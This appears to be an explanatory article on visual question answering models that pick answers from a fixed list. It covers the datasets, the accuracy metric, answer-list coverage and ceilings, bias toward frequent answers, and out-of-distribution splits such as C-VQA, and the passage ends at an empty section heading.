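# Testing visual question answering models that choose from a fixed list of answers on out-of-distribution questions

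## How visual question answering became a choice from a list

Visual question answering (VQA) is an artificial intelligence task in which a program receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language, and has to return the correct answer. For a photograph of a pizza with eight slices, the question might be "How many slices of pizza are there?" and the answer "8". Another question about the same photograph might be "Is this a vegetarian pizza?", which requires recognizing the toppings and knowing which are meat. Both questions appear in *VQA* (2015), by Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, which introduced the field's most widely used early dataset.

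Visual question answering (VQA) allows any answer, but from 2015 to the early 2020s most systems chose from a fixed answer list, usually the 1,000 to 3,500 most frequent answers in the training data. These systems are classification models, which score every answer on the list and output the one with the highest score. The leading models are now generative, which means they write an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. However, much of what researchers know about VQA failures comes from the period when most systems were classification models.

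### The datasets

For VQA v1, Agrawal and colleagues took 204,721 photographs from COCO, a large Microsoft collection of everyday scenes. Crowd workers wrote three questions per photograph, for a total of 614,163. They were told to write questions that any human could answer by looking at the photograph but that would stump an imaginary "smart robot". Ten other workers then answered each question with a brief phrase. About 38% of the questions have a yes or no answer, and 12% have a number as the answer. Researchers classify the rest as "other" and usually report accuracy for each group separately.

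VQA v2, the successor to v1, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) took each v1 question and looked for a similar image that would give it a different answer. Kabir, Haque and colleagues (2024) reproduce one such pair in *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms*, where the answer to "Who is wearing glasses?" is "man" for one picture and "woman" for the other.

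*Visual Genome* (2016) introduced a collection of images with detailed annotations of objects, attributes and relations. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, a review of the early field, report that it also has 1.7 million question-answer pairs on 108,249 images. It contains no yes/no questions, and 57% of its answers are single words, compared with 88% in VQA v1. Visual7W, a subset of Visual Genome, has 327,939 question-answer pairs on 47,300 images. In *Visual7W*, Zhu, Groth and colleagues (2015) gave each question four options. For questions with text answers, people wrote the three wrong options without looking at the image.

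For *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) used a program to turn Visual Genome's annotations into 22 million questions about 113,000 images. Many of the questions take several steps to answer, such as "Is there any milk in the bowl to the left of the apple?" They then cut these down to 1.7 million questions with a more even spread of answers. The whole set has only 1,878 possible answers.

VizWiz is the only dataset here whose questions come from people who needed the answer. For *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) collected over 31,000 questions that blind people had spoken into a phone after taking a picture, and had crowd workers supply ten answers to each. About 28% of the questions can't be answered from the image, often because the picture is blurred or misses the object, as with "What type of pills are these?"

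### How VQA accuracy works

Ten people often word an answer in several ways, so the standard score gives partial credit. Agrawal and colleagues defined it as

accuracy = min(n/3, 1)

where n is the number of annotators who gave exactly the same answer as the model. Before the comparison, the scoring script puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits and strips punctuation and articles. There is no allowance for synonyms.

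Kafle and Kanan print the ten answers to one v1 question, "Where is the dog?":

- "on floor" (twice)
- "floor"
- "on floor eating out of his dish"
- "eating out of his bowl"
- "feeding station"
- "by his food"
- "near food bowl"
- "inside"
- "in front of gray bowl, to right of trash can"

No answer to this question can earn full credit. A model that outputs "on the floor" scores 2/3, because its answer matches two annotators' answers after the script removes "the". "Floor" scores 1/3, and "next to its bowl" scores 0, although it means much the same as several of the listed answers.

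Many papers print a different formula, min(1, 0.3 × n), where n is the number of matching annotators. It comes from averaging the original score over all ten ways of leaving out one annotator, which Agrawal and colleagues do to make machine scores comparable with human ones. For "on the floor", eight of those ways keep both matching annotators (score 2/3) and two lose one of them (score 1/3), so the average is 0.6, which is 0.3 × 2. The same calculation gives 0.3 for one match, 0.9 for three and full credit for four or more. Two reported numbers are directly comparable only if they use the same version, since the two versions can differ by 0.1 on a single question.

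The score can also reward opposite answers to the same question. If eight annotators say "yes" and two say "no", a model that answers "no" still gets 0.6 or 0.67. Kafle and Kanan found that answering "yes" to every yes/no question in v1 earned 71% on those questions, although "yes" was the majority answer to only 58% of them. Humans reach only 83.3% on v1 as a whole because they disagree with each other. Neither 100% nor 50% is therefore a natural reference point, which is one reason to report a blind baseline (a predictor that never receives the image) next to any model.

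### From image and question to a score for every answer

The model that Agrawal and colleagues released with v1 shows the basic design, and later classification models mostly refine its parts:

1. A neural network with earlier training on object recognition turns the image into a vector of 4,096 numbers.
2. A recurrent network processes the question word by word and turns it into a second vector.
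3. Further layers bring both vectors to 1,024 numbers, and the model multiplies them element by element. This is the fusion step, after which a single vector represents image and question together.
4. A small network maps the fused vector to K scores, one for each entry of the answer list.
5. The model outputs the entry with the highest score.

The model chooses from the same K answers for every question. For "How many slices of pizza are there?", the candidates include "8", but also "yes", "tennis" and "white". The model has to learn from the training data that a "how many" question needs a number as its answer.

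The original model converts its raw scores z into probabilities with a softmax, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Training minimizes the cross-entropy, which is −log p of the correct answer when there is only one. Since the probabilities add up to one, raising one lowers the others. This is a problem when ten annotators answer each question, because they may give different correct answers. If six of them wrote "couch" and four wrote "sofa", training on the most frequent answer alone treats "sofa" as no better than "tennis".

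Teney, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering*, won the 2017 VQA Challenge with a different output step. Their model passes each raw score through its own sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that several answers can score high at once. The target sⱼ for answer j is the VQA accuracy that the answer would earn, and the loss for one question is the binary cross-entropy over all K entries, where ŝⱼ is the model's score:

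L = −Σⱼ [ sⱼ log ŝⱼ + (1 − sⱼ) log(1 − ŝⱼ) ]

In effect, the model learns to predict how much credit each answer in the list would receive in the test. This version scored 63.15% on the v2 validation set, compared with 60.47% for a softmax with a single correct answer.

That comparison changes both the output function and the use of all the annotators' answers. Teney and colleagues tested the two changes separately on a weaker version of the model. Replacing graded targets with all-or-nothing ones lowered the score by one to two points, depending on the cut-off, and then replacing the sigmoids with a softmax lowered it by about 0.9 more. So the annotators' disagreement seems to have been at least as useful as the sigmoids. *A Simple Loss Function for Improving the Convergence and Accuracy* (2017) proposes another way to use that disagreement, a "soft" cross-entropy that includes all the human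 answers to a question.

Most researchers built the list from the most frequent answers, taking 1,000 for v1 and around 3,000 for v2. Teney and colleagues kept every answer that was correct more than 8 times in the v2 training data, which gave 3,129 entries. Unlike most, they also tested how the length of the list affected the score. Models with lists of between 1,656 and 3,793 entries all scored within 0.2 points of each other. Only a cut to 278 entries lowered the score much, to 59.59%, and nearly all of the loss was on "other" questions. Doubling the list barely changed the score on a test set that resembled the training set, so developers had little reason to care about the answers they left out.

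A shorter list leaves some training questions without a correct answer on it. With a softmax and one target answer, these questions have no target to train towards, so researchers usually dropped them, as Hu, Chao and Sha (2018) describe in *Learning Answer Embeddings for Visual Question Answering*. With sigmoids, the target can be zero for every answer on the list, so Teney and colleagues kept these questions, which were roughly 7% of the v2 training questions. Their overall accuracy was virtually the same whether they kept or dropped them.

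### Why the field chose lists

Some early visual question answering models generated their answers as text. *Visual Question Answering* (Wu, Teney and colleagues, 2016), a survey of roughly the field's first two years, describes an early model by Malinowski and colleagues that wrote its answer word by word, and a variant by Ren and colleagues that fed the same kind of internal vector into a classifier for one-word answers. Most of the field followed the variant in using classifiers. Of the 29 models in the survey's overview, 21 classify and 8 generate, and 5 of those 8 look up facts in an external knowledge base.

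Visual question answering became a choice from a list in large part because free-text answers are hard to score. Image captioning already had automatic measures, such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a generated sentence shares with reference sentences, but these agreed poorly with human judgment. They are also of little use for one-word answers, where they only check whether two strings are identical. FM-IQA, an early dataset with full-sentence answers, was meant to be scored by human judges instead, which Kafle and Kanan considered impractical for most research groups. A developer can't hire judges to test every small change. Multiple choice was easy to score, but it shows the model the correct answer among the options, and Hu and colleagues point out that it is hard to write wrong options without including clues that they are wrong. Using short answers and string matching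 avoided these problems. In v1, 89% of answers are a single word, so restricting models to a list of common answers seemed to lose little.

Classifiers also scored higher than models that produced answers word by word. Hu and colleagues say so in general terms, and the results that Kafle and Kanan collected support this. On DAQUAR, a small early dataset of indoor scenes, the word-by-word model of Malinowski and colleagues reached 21.67%, while two later classifiers reached 28.98% and 29.3%. The classifiers also differed in how they processed the image and combined it with the question, so these results don't show how much of the gap is due to the answer list. Still, given these scores, a researcher in 2016 who wanted a good result would have built a classifier.

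### Answer priors and the two kinds of test

Questions that share their opening words, such as "what color is the" or "how many", form a question type. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) reports 65 question types in VQA v2. Each type has an answer prior, which is the distribution of its answers when the image is ignored. These priors are strong in VQA v1. Goyal and colleagues report that "tennis" is correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is" and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" gives 87% accuracy.

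A model can get many answers right without seeing the image by learning which answers are common. The simplest such baseline always gives the most popular training answer for the question type. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) gives the example of answering "tennis" to every "What sport" question. Agrawal and colleagues report that this baseline scores 37.54% on v1. Their best question-only network scores 50.39%, and their full model, which also uses the image, scores about seven points more, at 57.75%.

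Goyal and colleagues tried to remove this advantage with the pairs in VQA v2. They showed crowd workers the 24 images most similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen image. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both images in a pair, so it should get one of them wrong.

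The pairing was incomplete because workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions (a banana that is not yellow, for example, is hard to find). In about 9% of cases, the new majority answer was the same as the old one. The accuracy of the 2016 VQA Challenge winner, trained on v1, still fell from 60.36% on v1 to 54.22% on v2. A question-only network fell by a similar amount, from 48.21% to 41.40%, which is roughly what one would expect if much of the lost accuracy had come from the prior. But Hudson and Manning object that pairing leaves the answers to open questions largely unbalanced, and they cite blind models that still answer 67% of yes/no questions and 27% of open ones correctly on v2.

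Even if every pair were perfect, v2 would have a further limit. Training on the full v2 set brought the 2016 winner back up to 59.14%, but the v2 test questions come from the same process as the training questions. This makes v2 an in-distribution test, in which questions, images and answers are related in the same way as in training, so habits that help in training also help in the test. Agrawal, Kembhavi and colleagues (2017), in *C-VQA*, make this point about both versions of the dataset. In v1, for example, "tennis" is the most frequent answer to "what sport" in both the training and the validation data, so a high score there doesn't show whether a model recognizes tennis or has only learned to give that answer.

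An out-of-distribution test changes that relation between training and testing. Researchers use the term in a narrower and a wider sense. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* reserves it for splits designed so that the link between inputs and answers changes in ways irrelevant to the task, for instance by making "skiing" rather than "tennis" the usual sport. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, include any test data from a different distribution, and they train on one dataset and test on another. With a designed split, the tester knows what has changed and can trace a drop in accuracy to it. Switching datasets is closer to real use, but the images, phrasing and answers all change together, and some of the new answers may not be on the list.

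## Measuring what a fixed answer list excludes and why training favors frequent answers

A classification model can miss a correct answer for two reasons that have little to do with how well it recognizes images. The answer may be missing from the answer list, so no amount of training will let the model output it. The model may also almost never choose an answer that is on the list, because a more common answer to that kind of question scores higher. A photograph of a pangolin with the question "What animal is this?" will probably cause the first failure. A question about the color of a black plate may cause the second if most plates in the training data were white.

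A longer answer list can fix errors caused by missing answers, but it doesn't help with errors caused by training that favors frequent answers. To tell the two apart, a tester can check for each wrong output whether the list contained any answer that would have earned credit.

### Coverage and ceiling

Coverage is the share of questions whose correct answer is on the list. For N questions with correct answers yᵢ and an answer list A, it is

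coverage = (number of questions with yᵢ in A) / N

Hu and colleagues computed it for three datasets, always building the list from the most frequent correct answers in the training data:

| Dataset | Top 1,000 answers | Top 3,000 answers | Top 5,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 88% | 93% | 96% |
| Visual7W | 57% | 68% | 71% |
| Visual Genome | 61% | 72% | 76% |

A list of 1,000 answers looks adequate on VQA v2 but lacks a correct answer for 43% of Visual7W questions. Lengthening the list brings diminishing returns. Expanding it to 5,000 answers adds only 14 points of coverage on Visual7W, leaving more than a quarter of the questions without a correct answer. *Visual Genome* reports the same pattern for shorter lists. The top 100 answers cover 41.1% of its correct answers, the top 500 cover 57.3% and the top 1,000 cover 64.1%, compared with 63%, 75% and 80% for VQA v1. Coverage is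 well below the average for two of Visual Genome's question types, where the top 1,000 answers cover only 41.8% and 18.7%.

Coverage treats each question as having one correct answer. That is true of Visual Genome, but VQA v2 and VizWiz have ten human answers per question and give partial credit. The ceiling takes this into account. It is the accuracy that a model would reach if it always picked the best entry on its list:

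ceiling = (1/N) Σᵢ max over a in A of accᵢ(a)

where accᵢ(a) is the VQA accuracy that answer a would earn on question i.

Suppose six annotators call the animal in a picture "golden retriever", two write "dog", one writes "retriever" and one writes "puppy". Of these answers, only "dog" is on the list. The question adds nothing to coverage because the most frequent human answer is off the list. But "dog" matches two annotators, so under the rule min(1, 0.3 × n) the question adds 0.6 to the sum for the ceiling.

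The ceiling can also be below 100% for reasons unrelated to the list. On the earlier question "Where is the dog?", even a model that could give any answer would score at most 0.6. To measure how much the list lowers the ceiling, a tester should compute the ceiling twice, once with the list and once with every human answer allowed, and report the difference.

In their 2022 study of testing across datasets, Agrawal and colleagues report that their list of 3,129 answers covers 98.07% of the VQA v2 validation questions, but they put the ceiling on accuracy at 92.9%. The figures probably differ because a question counts as covered if the list contains any human answer to it, and many of these questions can earn only partial credit. On GQA, where each question has a single correct answer, the two figures nearly agree, at 99.79% and 99.9%.

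To compute a ceiling that others can check, a tester should:

1. Build the list from the training data alone, with the same cut-off as the model.
2. Apply the same text clean-up to the list and to the human answers. Agrawal and colleagues found that different clean-up rules shifted their ceilings slightly.
3. Score every human answer to each test question, and keep the highest score among the answers on the list.
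4. Average these scores separately for yes/no, number and "other" questions, because the first group is almost always fully covered and raises the overall figure.

Published ceilings don't always meet the first condition. For VizWiz, Agrawal and colleagues chose answers that appeared at least eight times in the training and validation sets combined, then tested on the validation set. Their ceiling for a VizWiz list on VizWiz questions is therefore somewhat too high.

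### What happens to the ceiling on another dataset

Agrawal and colleagues also computed how well a list from one dataset could do on the questions of another. In this table, each row is the dataset that supplied the list, and each column is the dataset with the test questions:

| List from (number of answers) | VQA v2 | GQA | Visual Genome | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 (3,129) | 92.9% | 96.7% | 65.1% | 43.6% |
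| GQA (1,533) | 73.5% | 99.9% | 44.8% | 36.6% |
| Visual Genome (3,449) | 52.7% | 62.4% | 74.2% | 32.3% |
| VizWiz (3,112) | 79.4% | 82.5% | 40.9% | 86.2% |

A classifier that always chose the best answer from a VQA v2 list would score 43.6% on VizWiz, a dataset of questions asked by blind people. Better image recognition could not raise the score above that.

The length of the list explains little of this, since the Visual Genome list is the longest of the four but allows only 52.7% on VQA v2. The lack of "yes" and "no" could account for most of the loss, because Visual Genome has no yes/no questions. Gurari and colleagues report that the most common answers in VizWiz are "unsuitable image" and "unanswerable", which people would rarely give for the clear photographs in VQA v2. They also found a long tail of answers that occur only once, which almost any list would exclude.

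The ceilings still don't explain most of the errors. In every combination of model, training data and test data, Agrawal and colleagues' classifiers scored at least 21.5 points below the ceiling, so they also failed on many questions for which the list contained a good answer.

A longer list also has a drawback, because each added answer has fewer training examples than the ones before it. *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) compared lists of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 answers for question-only models on VQA. The 2,000-answer list worked best with every way of encoding the question, even though the 4,000-answer list must have had the highest ceiling on accuracy.

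### Answers that are on the list but rarely chosen

*A-OKVQA* (2022), which introduced a dataset of questions that require common sense or world knowledge, breaks down accuracy by how often the correct answer appeared in training. Of the models it tested, ViLBERT and LXMERT are pretrained networks used as classifiers, and GPV-2 is a generative model.

| Occurrences of the answer in training | ViLBERT | LXMERT | GPV-2 |
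|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 10.16% |
| 6–10 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 12.12% |
| 11–20 | 3.68% | 4.29% | 22.60% |
| 21–50 | 10.97% | 13.73% | 31.04% |
| 51–100 | 19.95% | 20.18% | 38.40% |
| 101–200 | 26.53% | 26.69% | 41.60% |
| More than 200 | 35.91% | 34.31% | 44.69% |

The classifiers' list came from answers that appeared at least twice in training, so answers with six to ten occurrences should have been on it. Both classifiers still scored zero on them. The generative model did better on rare answers, but its accuracy also rose steeply with answer frequency, which suggests that the list is only part of the cause of low accuracy on rare answers.

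These numbers may also reflect that rare answers belong to harder questions, such as those about objects that are difficult to recognize. Kafle and Kanan (2017) tested this directly in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*. They built TDIUC, a dataset of about 1.65 million questions in 12 categories with only 1,618 different answers. They then selected all the questions whose answers occurred fewer than 1,000 times, 46,590 for training and 22,065 for testing. They trained the same model, MCB, once on the full dataset and once on the rare-answer questions alone, and tested both versions on the rare-answer test questions.

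| Question category | Trained on everything | Trained on rare answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 6.83% | 84.34% |
| Counting | 4.87% | 29.83% |
| Sport | 71.61% | 93.74% |
| Activity | 51.79% | 74.40% |
| Position | 25.16% | 29.59% |
| All questions | 38.55% | 50.11% |

The model trained on less data outperformed the model trained on the full set in every category. The full set included all the rare-answer examples, but the model trained on it still favored more common answers.

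Some of the second version's improvement must come from having an easier task, since it never had to consider "white" or "two". But the model also learned to tell the rare colors apart. Kafle and Kanan computed its accuracy on each rare color separately, and the average was 84.40%, whereas always guessing the same color would have scored at most 50%. The images therefore contained usable evidence about color that the fully trained model did not use. The small gain on position questions suggests that those are hard in themselves.

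Training favors answers that are common among similar questions, so a model can do poorly on an answer that is common overall. "No" is one of the most common answers in VQA v1, but 79% of the questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes". Kafle and Kanan tested a version of MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, that had been trained on VQA v1 and Visual Genome. They asked it whether an object was present, and the correct answer was "no" for half of the questions. It was right on 86.3% of the "yes" questions and 11.2% of the "no" questions. After training on TDIUC, where the two answers are equally common for such questions, the same design scored 95.02% and 92.26%.

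### How training comes to favor frequent answers

Most of this follows from the way a classifier learns. With a softmax output and one correct answer, the loss is −log p of that answer. Its gradient with respect to the raw score zₖ of answer k is

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability and yₖ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others. Training moves each score in the opposite direction. The correct answer's score therefore goes up in proportion to 1 − pₖ, and every other answer's score goes down in proportion to its own probability.

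Suppose 100 training questions begin "What color is the", and the answer is "white" for 80 of them and "black" for 20. Before training, each of the 3,000 answers on the list has a probability of 1/3,000. Over the 100 questions, the total upward push on "white" is 80 − 100/3,000, or almost 80. The push on "black" is almost 20, and each of the other 2,998 answers gets a downward push of about 0.03. So "white" at first rises about four times as fast as "black".

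The model can learn the answer frequencies from the opening words of the question alone, which are the same in all 100 cases and always push the scores the same way. The images vary, and to use them the model has to find the right object and learn what its color looks like. So the model tends to fit the answer frequencies first. Once it predicts 80% "white" and 20% "black" for all these questions, the total push on "white" is 80 − 100 × 0.8 = 0. After that, the score of "white" can improve only through features that differ between the questions, such as those from the image.

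The model has few chances to learn such features for rare answers. VQA v2 has 443,757 training questions. If an answer is correct for nine of them, each pass through the data raises its score nine times and lowers it slightly on the other 443,748 questions. Replacing the softmax with sigmoids, as Teney and colleagues did, doesn't change this much, because the gradient for each answer is still the predicted score minus the target.

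In principle, learning one answer could help a model learn related ones. Hu and colleagues give the example of "running" and "jogging" as answers to "What is the woman in the picture doing?". A person who knows what running looks like needs few pictures to learn about jogging. A standard classifier treats the two as unrelated classes, no closer to each other than to "pizza". When each question has only one correct answer, training on a picture labeled "running" even lowers the score of "jogging".

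Shevchenko, Teney and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Question Answering with Prior Class Semantics*, point out that the last layer of a classifier stores a row of weights for each answer, and that an answer's score is the product of its row and the vector for the image and question. The rows therefore act as learned representations of the answers, and two answers that occur with similar images and questions can end up with similar rows, so the classifier does not keep answers completely separate. But a classifier normally learns these rows from the training questions alone, so it has little data to learn a good row for an answer with nine examples.

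### When ignoring the image gives the best score

A model may give the same answer every time even if it has learned all it can from the images. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* illustrates this problem with color questions, where the usual answer in training is "white" and the correct answer in the test is "black". Some invented numbers show why a model might never say "black".

Suppose that "white" is correct for 80% of the plates in the training data and "black" for 20%. The visual evidence is imperfect and points to the right color 75% of the time. A model could then follow either of two rules:

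| Rule | White is correct 80% of the time | White is correct 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "white" | 80% | 20% |
| Answer whatever the image suggests | 75% | 75% |

A rule that ignores the image scores five points higher on the training data and on any test data like it, but 55 points lower if the proportions are reversed.

Combining both kinds of information doesn't help here. Out of 100 plates, 80 are white and 20 are black. The evidence suggests black for 15 of the black plates and 20 of the white ones. So 20 of the 35 plates that look black are white, and "white" is still the better answer. The image does change the model's probability for "black", which is 43% when the plate looks black and 8% when it looks white. But the model outputs only its most probable answer, which is "white" in both cases. For the model to answer "black" when a plate looks black, the evidence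 would have to be right more than 80% of the time.

A tester with access to the scores should therefore check them as well as the outputs. If the score of "black" rises whenever the object is black, the model has learned something about the color, but the prior outweighs it. If the score doesn't change, the model has not learned to recognize the color.

This argument applies, with or without a fixed list, to any model that is trained to give the correct answers in its data the highest possible probability (maximum likelihood training) and then outputs its likeliest answer. That includes a generative model that writes "white" one token at a time. Agrawal and colleagues note that a generative model can in principle write any answer, but is unlikely to write combinations of tokens that it rarely or never saw during training. For models trained on VQA v2 and tested on Visual Genome, they measured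 whether accuracy dropped most on the answers that were relatively rarer in VQA v2, and found a rank correlation of 0.51 for both the classification and generative versions of a model called ALBEF. A fixed list rules out the answers it omits, but it can't be the only reason that models underuse the rare answers it contains.

### The class-imbalance account and loss re-scaling

Classifiers in many areas of machine learning do badly on classes with few training examples, a problem known as class imbalance. Guo, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *Loss re-scaling VQA*, argue that reliance on the answer prior is this same problem, occurring separately within each question type. In their toy example, "2" is the correct answer to 80% of the "how many" questions and "4" to 4%. They call it a hard mistake when the model answers "4" and the truth is "2", and an easy mistake when it answers "2" and the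 truth is "4". They hypothesize that, late in training, hard mistakes produce a large loss and easy mistakes a small one, so training does little to correct the easy mistakes.

To test this, they froze a trained model called UpDn, ran it on its own training questions and recorded the loss for each combination of true and predicted answer. They report that hard mistakes had larger losses than easy ones. But they also say that the highest losses came from rare answers that the model mistook for "2", which are easy mistakes by their own definition.

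The hypothesis also fits poorly with the gradient. A model that had learned only the frequencies would give "4" a probability of 0.04, so its loss on a question with that answer would be −log 0.04, or about 3.2, compared with 0.2 for a question with the answer "2". Each rare example would produce a larger gradient than each common one, and the model would favor common answers because rare ones appear so seldom. The imbalance is well documented, but the claim about easy and hard mistakes has less support.

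Guo and colleagues also found that the gradients of the question encoder kept growing during training, while those of the final classification layer shrank. They conclude that the encoder is mainly responsible for learning the prior. The evidence is suggestive, but the size of a gradient shows only how strongly training is changing a part of the network, and the encoder could have been learning other things as well.

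Their remedy, loss re-scaling, gives each answer a weight that depends on how common it is within the question type. If nᵢ is the number of times answer i occurs there and n is the total for all answers, the weight is

μᵢ = (n − nᵢ) / nᵢ

This gives a weight of 0.25 for "2" and 24 for "4". Because large weights made training unstable, Guo and colleagues smooth all weights with log(1 + exp μᵢ) and cap them at 100. (Their formula has "max" where a cap requires "min".) After smoothing, the weights are about 0.83 and 24.

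The effect of these weights depends on the output function. With a softmax, a model given only the question type minimizes the re-scaled loss by making each answer's probability proportional to its weight times its frequency. That product is 0.83 × 0.80 = 0.66 for "2" and 24 × 0.04 = 0.96 for "4". The model would now give "4" a higher probability than "2", so the re-scaling has replaced one prior with another. With sigmoids, the weight multiplies the whole loss term for an answer, including the part that lowers the answer's score when the answer is wrong. The best score for a model given only the question type is therefore still the answer's frequency, and the weights mainly change which answers influence training most.

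The results are consistent with this difference. Guo and colleagues tested on VQA-CP v2, a rearrangement of VQA v2 in which the usual answers differ between training and test. They combined re-scaling with a learned filter against answers of the wrong kind, such as "yes" to a "how many" question. With sigmoids, re-scaling alone raised UpDn's score from 38.80% to 40.84%, and both components together raised it to 47.09%. With a softmax, re-scaling alone raised the score from 40.49% to 55.93%, and both together raised it to 57.02%. A method that makes common answers less likely has an advantage on such a split, whether or not the model has become better at using the image.

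On ordinary data, however, adding both components lowered accuracy. The sigmoid version of UpDn fell from 62.07% to 55.50% on VQA v2, and from 80.59% to 64.22% on its yes/no questions. We would expect this from the plate example, since a model that gives up a useful prior loses accuracy wherever the prior still holds.

### Diagnosing the failure with blind baselines

A tester can estimate how much the prior contributes to accuracy from the scores of blind baselines, which don't see the image. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* reports scores for two, the most frequent answer per question type and a question-only network, along with models that use the image. All were trained on the training set and tested on the validation set, so the v1 scores differ slightly from those in the original dataset paper, which used different splits.

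| Predictor | Dataset | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer per question type | v1 | 35.13% | 71.31% | 31.93% | 8.86% |
| Question-only network | v1 | 48.23% | 79.05% | 33.70% | 28.81% |
| MCB (uses the image) | v1 | 60.97% | 81.62% | 34.56% | 52.16% |
| Most frequent answer per question type | v2 | 32.06% | 64.42% | 26.95% | 8.76% |
| Question-only network | v2 | 43.01% | 67.95% | 30.97% | 27.20% |
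| MCB (uses the image) | v2 | 59.71% | 77.91% | 37.47% | 51.76% |

On v1, MCB beats the question-only network by 12.7 points overall. The gain is 23.4 points on "other" questions but only 2.6 on yes/no questions and 0.9 on number questions, so access to the image hardly improved counting. On v2, the gains are 10.0 points on yes/no questions and 6.5 on number questions, so the image matters more there. MCB's overall score doesn't show this, because it is slightly lower on v2 than on v1.

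A report will make a model seem to rely on the image more than it does if its only blind baseline always gives the most frequent answer for each question type. On v1, the question-only network scores 13 points higher than this baseline, mostly because of "other" questions. The opening words "What color is the" suggest "white", but the complete question "What color is the banana?" suggests "yellow".

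A high score from a question-only network shows that the answers are predictable from the questions, but a particular full model could still be using the image to get the same questions right. Shared errors are more informative, so a tester can take the questions that the question-only network gets wrong and count how often the full model gives the same wrong answer. If it often does, the model is probably following the prior even where the image contradicts it.

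Kafle and Kanan propose another check that needs no second model. Within each question category, they take the unweighted average of the accuracies for each distinct answer, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. If this normalized accuracy is much lower than ordinary accuracy, the ordinary score depends on frequent answers. For the attention version of MCB, normalizing lowered accuracy from 85.54% to 23.22% on questions about the kind of object, from 93.06% to 38.53% on questions about the scene, and only from 92.77% to 75.38% on questions about sports.

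Normalizing can also change which model scores higher. On questions about the kind of object, the competing model RAU had the higher ordinary accuracy, at 86.11%, but the lower normalized accuracy, at 21.67% against 23.22%. A gap this small needs some caution, because an answer with two test questions counts as much in the average as one with two thousand. It helps to report how many test questions each answer has, or to group answers by frequency as *A-OKVQA* does.

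## Building a test split from new combinations of known concepts

A person who has seen green apples and white plates can recognize a green plate the first time one appears. This ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalization. A classification model may lack it if it has learned that questions about plates go with the answer "white". To check, a tester can divide a dataset so that "green" and "plate" both occur in training, but questions about plates with the answer "green" occur only in the test split.

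In *C-VQA*, Agrawal and colleagues did this with VQA v1. They pooled its training and validation sets and divided them again in three steps:

1. **Reduce each question to its concepts.** They removed minor words such as "the" and put the rest in their base form. "What color are the cones?" and "What is the color of the cones?" both become [what, color, cone].
2. **Group the questions.** Questions with the same reduced form and the same answer go into one group, which then stays together.
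3. **Assign the groups greedily.** The algorithm goes through the groups in order and puts each one in the test set unless it is already in the training set. It also keeps a list of concepts that the test set contains and the training set still lacks. At each step, it moves the unassigned group that covers most of this list into the training set.

Six invented questions show how this works:

| Group | Questions | Answer |
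|---|---|---|
| A | "What color is the plate?", "What is the color of the plate?" | green |
| B | "What color is the apple?" | green |
| C | "What color is the plate?" | white |
| D | "What color is the apple?" | red |
| E | "What color is the car?" | red |

Group A goes into the test set, so the training set needs "what", "color", "plate" and "green". B and C each supply three of these. If the algorithm breaks the tie by order, B goes into training and only "plate" is still missing there. The next step adds nothing to the test set because B is already taken, but C supplies "plate" and goes into training. D then goes into the test set, which leaves "red" missing from training, and E supplies it.

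The training questions are about a green apple, a white plate and a red car, and the test questions are now about a green plate and a red apple. Both test questions also occur in training with a different answer, so a model that had memorized the training answers would get both wrong. Likewise, about 38% of the question strings in the real C-VQA test set also occur in training, always with a different answer.

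C-VQA has 246,574 training questions and 123,287 test questions. None of its test question-answer pairs occur in training, whereas 32.49% of the validation pairs do in the ordinary v1 split. The training set covers 73.5% of the distinct concepts in the test set and 98.8% of concept occurrences, so the uncovered concepts are mostly rare words. The same image can appear in both sets with different questions. To check whether this makes the test easier, Agrawal and colleagues divided v1 at random, also allowing images to appear in both sets, and accuracy rose by only about one point.

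### What happened to five models

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested five classification models on both splits. The last three columns give the drop in points for each kind of question.

| Model | v1 | C-VQA | Yes/no drop | Number drop | "Other" drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic v1 model | 54.23% | 46.69% | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Neural Module Networks | 54.83% | 49.05% | 7.4 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
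| Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) | 55.86% | 45.25% | 11.6 | 9.2 | 11.3 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.09% | 50.12% | 8.7 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| MCB | 60.97% | 54.15% | 10.3 | 9.7 | 4.3 |

The models' ranking also changed. SAN, which gives more weight to the image regions that matter for the question, fell from third place to last. MCB was second best on number questions in v1 and second worst in C-VQA.

All five models' accuracy fell most on yes/no questions, which allow very few new combinations. If "Is it daytime?" has the answer "no" in training, the only new pair C-VQA can form is the same question with "yes". Questions beginning "is it" mostly had the answer "no" in training and "yes" in the test. The basic model and MCB had their largest drops on these questions, at about 30 points each.

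The other three models had their largest drops, of 33 to 41 points, on questions beginning "what room is". "Living room" is a correct answer to these questions in the test but never in training, where the answers include "kitchen" and "bedroom". The training data does include "living room" as an answer to "Which room is this?", which counts as a different question because the reduction keeps "which" and "what" distinct. Despite training on this nearly identical question, the models still tended to answer "what room is" questions with one of the usual answers from training.

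### Why a modular design didn't prevent the drop

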